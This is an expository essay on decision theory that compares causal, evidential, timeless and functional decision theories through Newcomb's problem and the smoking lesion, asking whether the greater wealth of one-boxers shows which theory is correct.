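# Is higher expected utility a reliable way to choose between decision theories?

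## The rival decision theories and the claim that one of them earns more

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. Most decision theorists hold that she ought to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. They disagree about how to calculate that average when an act is evidence of some good or bad fact that it does nothing to cause. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the act whose effects are best in expectation, while followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the act they would most like to learn they had done.

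Since 2009 a few writers, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Nate Soares, have proposed alternatives to both: updateless decision theory (UDT), timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Defenders of TDT and FDT argue for them largely on the grounds that agents who follow them get more of what they want than agents who follow CDT. Whether that is true is a separate question from whether it would make the newer theories correct.

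### Expected utility and dominance

The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent wants it, given everything she cares about. Probabilities here are her degrees of confidence, from 0 to 1. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if she does the act, then adds the results.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, her week will be dull, and passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If she does not, her week will be fun, and passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

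The student might instead have reasoned that she is better off not studying, whatever happens. If she passes, she is better off having had fun (5 against 1), and if she fails, she is again better off having had fun (−2 against −8). Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it is better in every state. Choosing the dominant act is a mistake here because studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning works only where the states are independent of the acts, which can mean two things. The states may be probabilistically independent, so that the act is no evidence about which state obtains, or causally independent, so that the act has no influence on which state obtains. The student's states are independent in neither sense, so everyone agrees that dominance reasoning fails in her case.

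### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which one kind of independence holds without the other, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states it as follows, with dollars standing for utility. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, and put the million in box B if and only if the forecast was that she would take only box B. The predictor has now left, and the contents of box B can no longer change.

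| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The argument for taking both boxes ("two-boxing") is a dominance argument. The upper row pays $1,000 more in either column, and nothing the agent does now can change which column she is in. The student's case is different because studying does affect whether she passes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a version that goes back to Nozick, in which a friend has seen inside box B and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise her to take both boxes whether box B is empty or full. The agent therefore knows, without asking, what a fully informed adviser would recommend.

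The argument for taking only box B ("one-boxing") starts from the predictor's record. An agent who one-boxes can be 99% confident of finding the million, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent who two-boxes can be 99% confident that box B is empty, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, and a predictor equally reliable about both kinds of chooser, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

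Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than half a century without settling it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking only one.

### The smoking lesion problem

The smoking lesion problem is the standard reason to doubt that good news is a good guide to action, a conclusion one might draw from Newcomb's problem alone. In this hypothetical, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have a lesion in the arteries that makes them love smoking and gives them a fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion and can do nothing about it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

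Deciding to smoke would be terrible news for the agent, since smokers tend to have the lesion. But refraining would cost her the $1,000 without removing the lesion. Most people who consider the case think she should smoke, and that someone who refrains to avoid the bad news has confused a symptom with a cause.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) prefers a version about chewing gum, because readers know that smoking really does cause cancer. In this version, a gene makes its carriers likely to chew gum and prone to deadly throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects against abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing therefore lowers the risk in both groups, even though it is evidence that the chewer carries the gene.

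The smoking case is a weaker test of EDT than it looks. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has the bad news, and acting on the desire adds nothing to it. Once she takes the desire into account, even an evidential decision theorist can smoke. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", after the felt urge it relies on. Blocking it requires assuming that the agent does not know her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves end by calling the problem "badly confused" and recommending that philosophers abandon it. They add that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. However, many proponents of the tickle defence think the same reasoning leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Below, "EDT" means the plain version, which takes one box and refrains from smoking.

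### The rules of EDT and CDT

Both theories have the same general form. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* if *a*),

where U is utility, P is probability, and Σ means that one adds up the products over all the outcomes. The disagreement is over "P(*o* if *a*)", the probability of an outcome if the agent does the act. Evidential decision theorists read it as ordinary conditional probability:

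EDT: choose the *a* that maximises Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*).

The agent supposes she has learned that she will do *a*, revises all her beliefs accordingly, and works out how good she then expects the world to be. The figures of $990,000 and $11,000 above come from this kind of calculation. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the smoking lesion case gives the same figures, with $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking.

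Causal decision theorists want the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent were to do the act. There are several ways to write this down. Yudkowsky and Soares use the notation of Judea Pearl, whose causal graphs represent which variables influence which:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | do(*a*)).

The operation "do" sets the act directly, recalculates everything causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else as it was. In Newcomb's problem, the content of box B is not downstream of the choice, so the agent's probability *p* that the box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing therefore has the higher expected value by $1,000 whatever *p* is, and smoking is ahead by $1,000 in the lesion case for the same reason.

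The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several formulations of the theory, and David Lewis's makes the point without any special operation. The agent lists the hypotheses K about how the things she cares about depend on her acts, then computes Σ P(K) × U(K & *a*) for each act *a*. The probabilities P(K) are the same for every act. The usual version of Newcomb's problem needs only two hypotheses, that the box is full and that it is empty, and the dominance argument follows directly.

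### Choosing the output of a computation

Nozick posed an influential challenge to one-boxers. If they would follow dominance in cases like the smoking lesion but not in Newcomb's problem, they need to explain the difference. Many causal decision theorists think there is no relevant difference, because in both problems a background fact that the agent cannot influence determines whether she gets the million, and her act determines only whether she gets the extra thousand.

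Yudkowsky thinks Newcomb's problem differs from the gum case because the predictor responds to how the agent will decide and the gene does not. He thinks even a causal decision theorist should be able to see this. If she could bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes a prediction, she would, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. But she would refuse to bind herself to avoiding gum, because no commitment could affect her genes.

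Under TDT, an agent chooses by treating her decision as the output of a computation and asking which output would be best, given that the same output will appear wherever that computation is carried out. A good predictor uses a model of the agent to run through her reasoning in advance, so the computation occurs both in the predictor's forecast and in her head. The predictor has therefore probably filled box B if the computation yields "one box" and probably left it empty if it yields "two boxes". The agent prefers the first outcome, so she takes one box.

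Yudkowsky's blog post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains why an agent should reason about a computation instead of treating her choice and the forecast as two effects of her earlier state of mind. Suppose two envelopes containing copies of one letter are sent to Mars and Venus. Someone who has already read the letter learns nothing about the Venus envelope by opening the one on Mars, because she already knows the common cause of their contents. Now suppose two calculators are sent instead, both set to multiply 123 by 456. An observer who has inspected every part of both machines is still uncertain about the arithmetic until she does the multiplication herself, so when one shows 56,088 she can infer what the other will show. Yudkowsky concludes that a causal graph of the situation needs an extra node for the result of the calculation, with arrows to both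 machines. In Newcomb's problem, the extra node stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure, with arrows to her act and to the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares later gave this relation a name. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Causal dependence is a special case, and mere correlation does not count: if two calculators both happen to be pink, repainting one would leave the other pink. Their rule for FDT is CDT's rule with the intervention moved. Let D be the output of the agent's decision function on the beliefs she has. Then

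FDT: choose the *a* that maximises Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | do(D = *a*)).

Setting D to "one box" makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 0.01. The expected values are then $990,000 and $11,000, the same as EDT's, but the agent calculates them by changing only what depends on her decision function. In the lesion problem, the probability of cancer does not depend on D, so smoking has the higher expected utility.

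| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| EDT | Take only box B | Refrain |
| TDT | Take only box B | Smoke |

The last row shows TDT's main attraction, which is that a single rule recommends both one-boxing and smoking. People who made both choices had seemed to switch between EDT and CDT to suit themselves.

That rule is incomplete. Logic fixes a decision function's output for given inputs, so an agent who imagines a different output is imagining an impossibility, like a different sum for 6288 + 1048. There is no accepted method for reasoning from such suppositions. There is also no general way to find subjunctive dependencies, as there is for causal ones with Pearl's methods. Yudkowsky and Soares admit both points and call the second perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Their formula assumes that the agent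 already has a graph of these dependencies. It is fairly clear how to draw the graph for Newcomb's problem. It is less clear when a predictor relies on something cruder than a model of the agent's reasoning, and FDT's advice then depends on how one fills in the graph.

### How TDT, UDT and FDT are related

Dai published the idea of UDT on the blog LessWrong in 2009, and Vladimir Nesov and others there helped develop it. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation. She picks the policy that is best by her prior beliefs and follows it whatever she sees, instead of choosing the best act given what she has observed. In his post, Yudkowsky describes UDT as "even stranger" than his own theory, because the agent never revises the weights she gives to the ways the world might be, even after evidence has ruled some of them out.

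Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gives the fullest statement of TDT. FDT is TDT's successor and has a tidier formal rule. In the version published in 2017, the agent chooses single acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which she chooses whole policies. That version is close to UDT. They believe the choice between the two versions matters only in problems with several agents.

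The three theories agree about Newcomb's problem, but they can differ when the agent learns something before she acts, for instance if she can see into box B. Later sections name the version each source discusses.

### The claim under test

Yudkowsky and Soares measure a decision theory by "utility achieved", by which they mean the utility one would expect an agent to get on average if she faced the problem repeatedly. They claim that, by this measure, FDT agents do better than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, better than EDT agents in the smoking lesion problem, and better than both in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she expects him to pay her afterwards. Yudkowsky had made a similar claim for TDT, which he presented as a systematic procedure that ends up "maximally rewarded" in problems of this kind.

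Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to "fair" problems, roughly those in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand, and they assume that her beliefs about her situation are accurate. Outside those limits, no theory can always earn the most, since a predictor could give a million dollars to followers of CDT and nothing to anyone else. Even within them, the claim is a generalisation from examples. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT earns less than a rival, but they acknowledge that they do not know whether FDT is optimal, or even how to define optimality formally.

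They want results to decide the matter because they think dominance cannot. Each theory, they argue, has its own version of dominance. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing if one holds the prediction fixed while varying the act. For an FDT agent, that is like imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer while the laws of arithmetic stay the same. If one instead holds fixed the fact that the prediction nearly always matches the act, two-boxing no longer dominates. This is a fair reply to anyone who offers dominance as independent support for CDT, but it doesn't answer the causal decision theorist's main thought, which is that the money is already in the box or not, and no choice made now will change that.

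A defender of TDT or FDT may infer from the claim about utility that the theory is the correct account of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this inference cautiously, writing that success in fair problems "suggests that FDT may be the correct normative theory". The inference needs a further premise, that the correct theory is the one whose followers do best in fair problems. Someone can fully accept the claim about utility and still reject this premise.

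Causal decision theorists took roughly that position decades before TDT existed. In a 1978 paper that is one of the founding statements of CDT, Allan Gibbard and William Harper considered the objection that evidential agents tend to leave Newcomb's experiment as millionaires while causal agents do not. In the passage Yudkowsky quotes, they do not dispute this, but conclude that a good enough predictor can reward irrational choices richly if she wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the causalist answer: "One-boxing is irrational even if one-boxers prosper." So the two sides mostly agree about who ends up with the money in Newcomb's problem but disagree about what one may infer from it, which philosophers discuss as the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument.

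The agreement does not hold in every case, because the result depends on which agents one compares. In the chewing-gum problem, people who avoid gum live longer on average than people who chew it, and a causal agent who carries the gene can foresee that she will do worse than the abstainers. Yudkowsky denies that this counts against her, since the abstainers mostly lack the gene and would have done better than she did whatever either of them chose. A two-boxer may want to say the same about the people who found a full box.

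## What "higher expected utility" can mean

The claim that TDT has higher expected utility than CDT could mean at least four things. It could mean that the act TDT recommends has higher causal expected utility, higher evidential expected utility, or higher value as TDT itself calculates it. It could also mean that people who choose as TDT recommends get more on average. These four quantities can rank the options differently.

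Decision theories disagree about how probable an outcome is, supposing the agent takes a given action, and not about how valuable the outcome is. Yudkowsky and Soares quote James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, who writes that decision theories are not "competing theories of value" but differ over "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Yudkowsky likewise describes the dispute between EDT and CDT as "purely over probability assignments".

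### The values in Newcomb's problem

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses a wartime example to illustrate two ways of supposing something. If Nazi Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never did. If Germany had had them, he would probably have used them, given what he was like. In the first case, we add the supposition to everything we already believe, which gives the probabilities used in evidential expected utility. In the second, we imagine history going differently from a certain point and work forwards, which gives the probabilities used in causal expected utility.

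In Newcomb's problem, the causal values depend on *p*, the agent's credence that box B is full. That credence depends on what she expects to do. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, *p* is 0.01 if she is sure she will take both boxes and 0.99 if she is sure she will take one. TDT's values here are the same as the evidential ones.

| Quantity | Take only box B | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
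| Evidential expected utility | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Value computed by TDT or FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Average return of people who choose this way | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal expected utility, agent sure she will take both | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal expected utility, agent sure she will take one | $990,000 | $991,000 |

An agent who knows she is about to take both boxes expects $11,000 whichever theory she holds. The theories differ on what she would have got by taking one box, which is $10,000 under causal decision theory and $990,000 under the others. Similarly, a committed one-boxer can expect $990,000 under every theory, but taking both boxes would have brought her $991,000 under causal decision theory and $11,000 under the others.

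The causal figures are accurate forecasts of the agent's winnings only if *p* takes account of her own choice. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent who overlooks this and sets *p* at 0.63 because she has heard that the predictor filled box B on 63 of the last 100 occasions. Someone then offers her a third button, which takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on box B being full, with $500 back if it is. She calculates that the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But with our predictor, people who take both boxes find the million only 1% of the time, so she would lose $95 on the bet on average. A careful causal agent avoids the mistake by using the credence she will have once she has decided. That corrects her forecast, but she still calculates that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one.

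### Each theory wins by its own measure

CDT recommends whichever act has the highest causal expected utility, so no theory can recommend a better act by that measure. The same is true of EDT and evidential expected utility, and of TDT and the value TDT computes. If "TDT has higher expected utility" means that its recommendations score best by TDT's own calculation, the claim is true but gives nobody a reason to adopt the theory. A causal decision theorist can just as truthfully say that two-boxing has the higher expected utility, by exactly $1,000. To persuade someone who doesn't already accept TDT, its defender needs a measure by which TDT doesn't win by definition.

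Observing outcomes cannot settle the matter if, as Yudkowsky argues, all three theories are unfalsifiable. Once she knows her own choice, a two-boxer predicts that she will probably leave with $1,000, and she does. A one-boxer predicts $1 million and usually gets it. The theories disagree only about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, which nobody observes.

Yudkowsky imagines a defender of each theory proposing an experiment. The evidential theorist would look at what happens to other people who choose differently from her. The timeless theorist would tell her opponent to try the other act just once, out of curiosity. A good predictor would foresee the whim, so a two-boxer who tried taking one box would find it full. The causal theorist would have some outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the one-box button for him, and he would leave with nothing, as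 he expected. Each experiment would probably come out as its proposer predicts, but the theories disagree about which one reveals what the agent would have got by choosing differently.

### Average return

The average return of people who choose in a certain way looks more promising, because it is an amount of money that anyone could add up, whatever theory they hold. Gallow develops the idea in *Riches and Rationality* through a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, who have just played Newcomb's game against a predictor with 90% reliability. Chloe points out that she could have been lucky and won $1,001,000. Erica replies that one game proves nothing and that they should compare what each would make on average over many games. She calculates that she would average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while Chloe would average 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

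Erica is relying on the weak law of large numbers, which applies when someone plays a game repeatedly, with the same chances each time and no run affecting another. For any margin of error, however small, the probability that the player's average winnings fall within that margin of the expected winnings approaches 100% as the number of runs grows. With our 99% predictor, someone who takes both boxes 100 times has about a 37% chance of never finding the million, in which case she averages only $1,000. Luck matters much less over 10,000 runs. Her average will very probably be within $3,000 of $11,000, and a one-boxer's will very probably be within $3,000 of $990,000.

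A second reason to keep the runs from affecting one another is that the predictor may learn from the agent's earlier choices. If she does, taking one box now may cause her to fill the box next time. Yudkowsky points out that a causal agent might then take one box for purely causal reasons. Giving up $1,000 today is worth it if it raises the chance of getting $1 million tomorrow by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Causal agents could get rich in such a series, and we would learn about the value of a good reputation instead of about Newcomb's problem. Chloe says she would reconsider two-boxing if her choices had this effect, because she would no longer be facing the same decision.

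To rule out reputation effects, the predictor could make all her forecasts before the first game, perhaps from a single brain scan. But then, as Chloe observes, the contents of every box in the series are already fixed when the first choice is made. Chloe objected to comparing her winnings with Erica's in a single game because Erica's million was there before Erica chose, and the same objection applies to each game in a series of 10,000.

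A deeper problem with treating average return as neutral is that the law of large numbers implies that averages approach expected values, but not which expected values to use. In Erica's long run, box B is full in 90% of the games where she takes one box and 10% of those where Chloe takes both. EDT uses those same frequencies as its conditional probabilities, so her averages must match the evidential values. But the law also applies to a series in which box B is full in a fixed proportion *p* of the games, whatever the player does. The averages then approach 1,000,000*p* for one box and 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 for two. "In the long run" could describe either series. The next section discusses whether the second gives the two players more equal opportunities.

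### Who faces the same choice?

Comparing the average payoffs of different choices is only informative if the people making them are in the same situation. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a game with two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde". Anyone who presses the button matching her hair colour gets a million if she is blonde and a thousand if she is dark-haired. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" wins a million, but a dark-haired player has no reason to copy them. The average for each button mixes people who could win a million with people who could not.

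Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, argues that every comparison of winnings depends on a judgement of this kind. He is replying to Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT and thinks one should compare people who have the same information when they choose. A dark-haired player knows her hair colour, so her situation differs from a blonde player's. But nobody in Newcomb's problem knows what is in box B, so by Ahmed's standard all the players face the same choice, and one-boxers do better. Schwarz thinks one should compare people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box. Players then do better by taking both boxes, whether box B is full or empty.

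Schwarz says Ahmed cannot justify his way of counting without assuming something like EDT, and admits that he has no neutral justification for his own. Defenders of FDT count differently from both, sometimes treating people who have seen different things as facing the same problem. Schwarz concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments "always beg the question".

That is right about arguments between committed opponents, but perhaps too harsh about someone who is undecided. She may find it more natural to group people by what they know than by facts hidden from them, and if so, the wealth of one-boxers may move her. Even then, she is persuaded by her view about which people are relevantly alike. The fact that one-boxers end up richer adds nothing further, because causal decision theorists already accept it.

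### Testing the measure on the smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem is a good check on average return because, as in Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know the relevant background fact. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a version with different numbers and a gene instead of the lesion. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not.

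The evidential expected utility of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. If the frequencies in the population match these credences, smokers will also average −7 and abstainers −2. The causal values come out the other way round. If *c* is the agent's credence that she will get cancer, smoking is worth 1 − 10*c* and abstaining is worth −10*c*, so smoking is ahead by 1 whatever *c* is. (These figures assume that the agent cannot tell from her own desires whether she has the gene, so that the tickle defence does not apply.)

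So abstainers do better on average than smokers, just as one-boxers do better than two-boxers. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the two problems match exactly. They model an evidential agent facing the lesion by relabelling their probabilities for Newcomb's problem. "One-box" becomes "refrain", "full" becomes "alive", and the predisposition to take both boxes becomes the lesion. The payoffs are also the same, so the averages are again $990,000 for those who refrain and $11,000 for those who smoke. If a measure based only on how often each choice is followed by each result favours one-boxing, it must favour abstaining by the same amount.

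Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless say that an agent who takes one box and smokes does best in terms of "utility achieved". Since utility achieved is itself an average over repeated runs, how can smokers do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares may be comparing people who follow different theories, rather than people who perform different acts. Suppose half the followers of FDT and half the followers of EDT have the lesion. In their formal model, only people with the lesion enjoy smoking, so FDT agents smoke only if they have it. FDT agents with the lesion average $11,000 and those without it average $990,000, which makes $500,500 overall. EDT agents all refrain, so they average $10,000 with the lesion and $990,000 without it, or $500,000 overall. FDT agents therefore average $500 more. They also do better than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor fills the opaque box for FDT agents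 and leaves it empty for CDT agents.

This is a better measure than the average for each act, and it gives the ranking Yudkowsky and Soares want, but only because we assumed that the lesion is equally common in both groups. That assumption fails in one version of Yudkowsky's own chewing-gum problem. Nearly everyone in it is an evidential decision theorist who lacks the dangerous gene, but a mutation has turned carriers of the gene, and only them, into a different kind of decision theorist, whom he calls X-theorists. The X-theorists chew gum, which protects them a little, but 89% of them die of throat abscesses, compared with 11% of the evidential theorists, who avoid gum.

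Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if each group's decision computation had returned a different answer. By this test, both groups do better to chew gum, because 99% of the X-theorists would have died without it instead of 89%, and 8% of the evidential theorists would have died with it instead of 11%. EDT's followers have a far better average return than the X-theorists, but Yudkowsky does not conclude from this that EDT is the better theory here, and hardly anyone would.

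These comparisons are sensible, but nobody in the story ever gets the 99% or the 8%. They are estimates of what would accompany a different decision, and they hold the gene fixed while the output of the computation varies. In Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares let the contents of box B vary with that output. Their measure therefore counts the full box in favor of one-boxing but doesn't count abstainers' good health in favor of abstaining. A causal decision theorist holds both the gene and the box's contents fixed, and a plain evidential theorist lets both vary. A table of average winnings can't show which of these approaches is right, because the averages in the two problems can be identical.

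Yudkowsky and Soares count FDT's better performance than EDT in the lesion problem as an advantage, but one can call it better only after deciding what to hold fixed. They might object that the problem is a poor test, since they think it is confused and unfair to EDT. That may excuse EDT for getting the case wrong, but it doesn't make their measure more neutral.

### Why a predictor might differ from a lesion

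Proponents of FDT treat the two cases differently because the predictor works out what the agent will decide, while nothing in the process that causes cancer does.

If everyone changed their way of deciding at once, the link between the choice and the million in Newcomb's problem would survive, but the link between smoking and cancer would not. Yudkowsky points out that if everyone who reasons alike decided to avoid gum, avoiding it would no longer be evidence that a person lacks the gene. Similarly, if half of 1,000 people have Yudkowsky and Soares's lesion, about 500 will get cancer whether they all smoke or all refrain. But of 1,000 people facing Newcomb's predictor, about 990 will find a full box if they all one-box, and about 10 will if they all two-box.

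This difference is real, and a causal decision theorist can accept every one of these figures. She will say that the people were already one-boxers or two-boxers when the predictor examined them, and that these dispositions caused the predictions. As Schwarz says, everyone agrees that an agent who could choose her disposition before the prediction should choose to be a one-boxer. But the person standing in front of the boxes has no such choice. She can no more affect the contents of box B now than she can affect whether she was born with a lesion. For the causalist, the thought experiment about 1,000 people shows what sort of person it is useful to be, but not what the agent should do once she faces the boxes.

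Gallow's Chloe makes a similar point with a variation on the game. The predictor pays the contents of box B into the player's bank account the day before, so the player only decides whether to take the $1,000 in the transparent box. Erica agrees that this is the same problem in all relevant respects and says she would still leave the $1,000. Chloe thinks the million is now plainly like an inheritance. Rich heirs are not necessarily wise investors, she argues, and we judge an investor by what her decisions added to her fortune. She proposes to judge a choice by the wealth it creates, which is the difference between what the player has and what she would have had if she had chosen differently. By this standard, taking both boxes earns $1,000 and taking one box loses $1,000.

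Chloe's measure treats the predictor and the lesion alike, since smoking also adds $1,000 to what the agent would otherwise have had. But it is no more neutral than Erica's, because it assumes that the million would still have been there if a one-boxer had taken both boxes. Erica says she gave up the thousand "in order to get the million", Chloe answers that the million was there either way, and neither has an argument that the other must accept.

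Yudkowsky and Soares consider the same disagreement from the point of view of an FDT agent who is about to take one box. She is 99% sure that box B is full, so why not take both? They reply that she is sure of this because she is confident that her decision function returns "one box", and that if she imagines it returning "two boxes", she must also imagine that box B is probably empty. A causal decision theorist thinks she should keep the 99% when she imagines taking both. Two-boxing is worth $991,000 if the probability that box B is full is 0.99, and $11,000 if it is 0.01. Whether TDT and FDT recommend the better act in Newcomb's problem depends on which probability is right.

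Yudkowsky gives four reasons for preferring TDT's way of imagining a different choice. One is that agents who use it "actually win" on problems like Newcomb's. That reason is weak here, because in the gum problem we have to know what to hold fixed before we can say who won. The other three don't depend on winnings. A timeless agent who has not yet decided doesn't have to imagine anything she knows to be impossible, whereas a causal agent has to imagine that he and the predictor's model of him run the same computation and reach different answers. A timeless agent also describes her own situation exactly as she would describe another person's. And if she tries the other act once, out of curiosity, she gets the result she predicted, while a causal agent who plans to do so has to revise his predictions first. A causal decision theorist will say that this last difference only shows that the predictor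 foresaw the experiment.

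## The argument from greater wealth and the reply about unequal opportunities

A two-boxer expects to leave Newcomb's problem with about $1,000, and she knows that one-boxers usually leave with $1 million. One-boxers have long thought this should embarrass her, and they taunt her with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

### The premises and the disputed step

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in numbered steps, which go roughly like this:

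1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore, one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. Therefore, CDT tells anyone who faces the problem to take the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational, whatever CDT says.

Causal decision theorists accept the first two steps. They can also accept step 3, if it means only that one-boxers as a group end up richer than two-boxers. But step 4 is about the options open to one person. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 thinks she would have left with nothing if she had taken one box, and the averages for the two groups are consistent with that. Schwarz compares the argument to telling a poor traveller to fly first class because the people in first class are rich.

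In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells notes that a one-boxer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. But "expected return" here means evidential expected utility, so the new premise restates EDT. Wells thinks the one-boxer does better to point out that one-boxers are richer on average and argue that the best explanation is that they choose well and two-boxers choose badly.

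Arguments of this kind sometimes work. In one of Wells's examples, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. A player may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Players who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and players who pay lose $2,000. Both groups find the check equally often, so the only plausible explanation of the gap is that paying is foolish.

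In another example, an observer looks at the player's eyes and puts the million in the opaque box only if they are blue. If blue-eyed players tend to take one box and everyone else takes both, one-boxers will be far richer. But they are rich because of their eyes, and each of them has left $1,000 behind for no reason. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is like this. He imagines the predictor scanning the player's brain for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then rich because people with the property usually get a chance at the million and others usually don't.

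A one-boxer can question the comparison. A player knows her eye colour before she chooses, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes in the blue-eyes game. Eye colour also has nothing to do with how she decides, whereas the neural property presumably does, since the predictor uses it to predict her choice. Having the property and being the sort of person who chooses one box may be the same thing. Even so, Wells has shown that anyone who cites the wealth of one-boxers must also argue that it came from choosing well.

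### The causalist's reply

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, gives the standard causalist answer, which Gibbard and Harper had given before him. Two-boxers fail to get rich because nobody offered them riches. When they chose, "there were no millions to be had". One-boxers got millions because the predictor had reserved the money for people who would choose irrationally. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since she fills the box before anyone chooses.

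Lewis then asks whether one-boxers should at least grant the general principle, that a good enough predictor can make rational people poorer whatever rationality turns out to be. He concludes, with regret, that they need not. Imagine that the predictor changes sides and announces that she will now fill the box only for people who she predicts will do what EDT calls irrational. There are three possibilities:

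- If EDT recommends taking both boxes, the million goes to people who take one. Taking one box is then excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends taking one.
- If EDT recommends taking one box, the million goes to people who take both, so EDT recommends taking both.
- If EDT is indifferent, the opaque box is always empty. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so EDT is not indifferent.

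Each possibility contradicts itself, so no predictor can convincingly announce this policy. She can convincingly announce that she rewards acts that are irrational according to CDT, because her announcement doesn't change which act has the better effects.

Someone might object that EDT could consistently recommend taking both boxes here. An agent who is certain that she will do the rational thing expects an empty box, so she may as well take the $1,000. Lewis replies that an agent who is still deliberating is not yet certain what she will do.

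If Lewis is right, an evidentialist can never be sure, when she chooses, that the irrational option is the one that will pay. She can therefore keep treating foreseeable poverty as a mark of irrationality, and a causalist can keep refusing to, which Lewis calls a standoff. Causalists sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from the slogan that the predictor rewards irrationality. One-boxers don't have to accept that slogan, because it assumes that one-boxing is irrational.

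### Rachel and Irene

James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), considers whether a two-boxer can admit to envy. In his example, a psychologist pays $1 million into a person's bank account if he thinks she will refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel takes it and is not. Rachel explains that she knew she was the type who takes the money, and that the psychologist knew it too, so she could expect that the million was not in her account and that $1,000 was the most she could get.

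Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like Irene. Joyce thinks Rachel can and should say yes, since being the type of person who refuses would have made her rich. But saying yes doesn't commit Rachel to thinking that she should have refused, because she "is wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice", as Joyce puts it.

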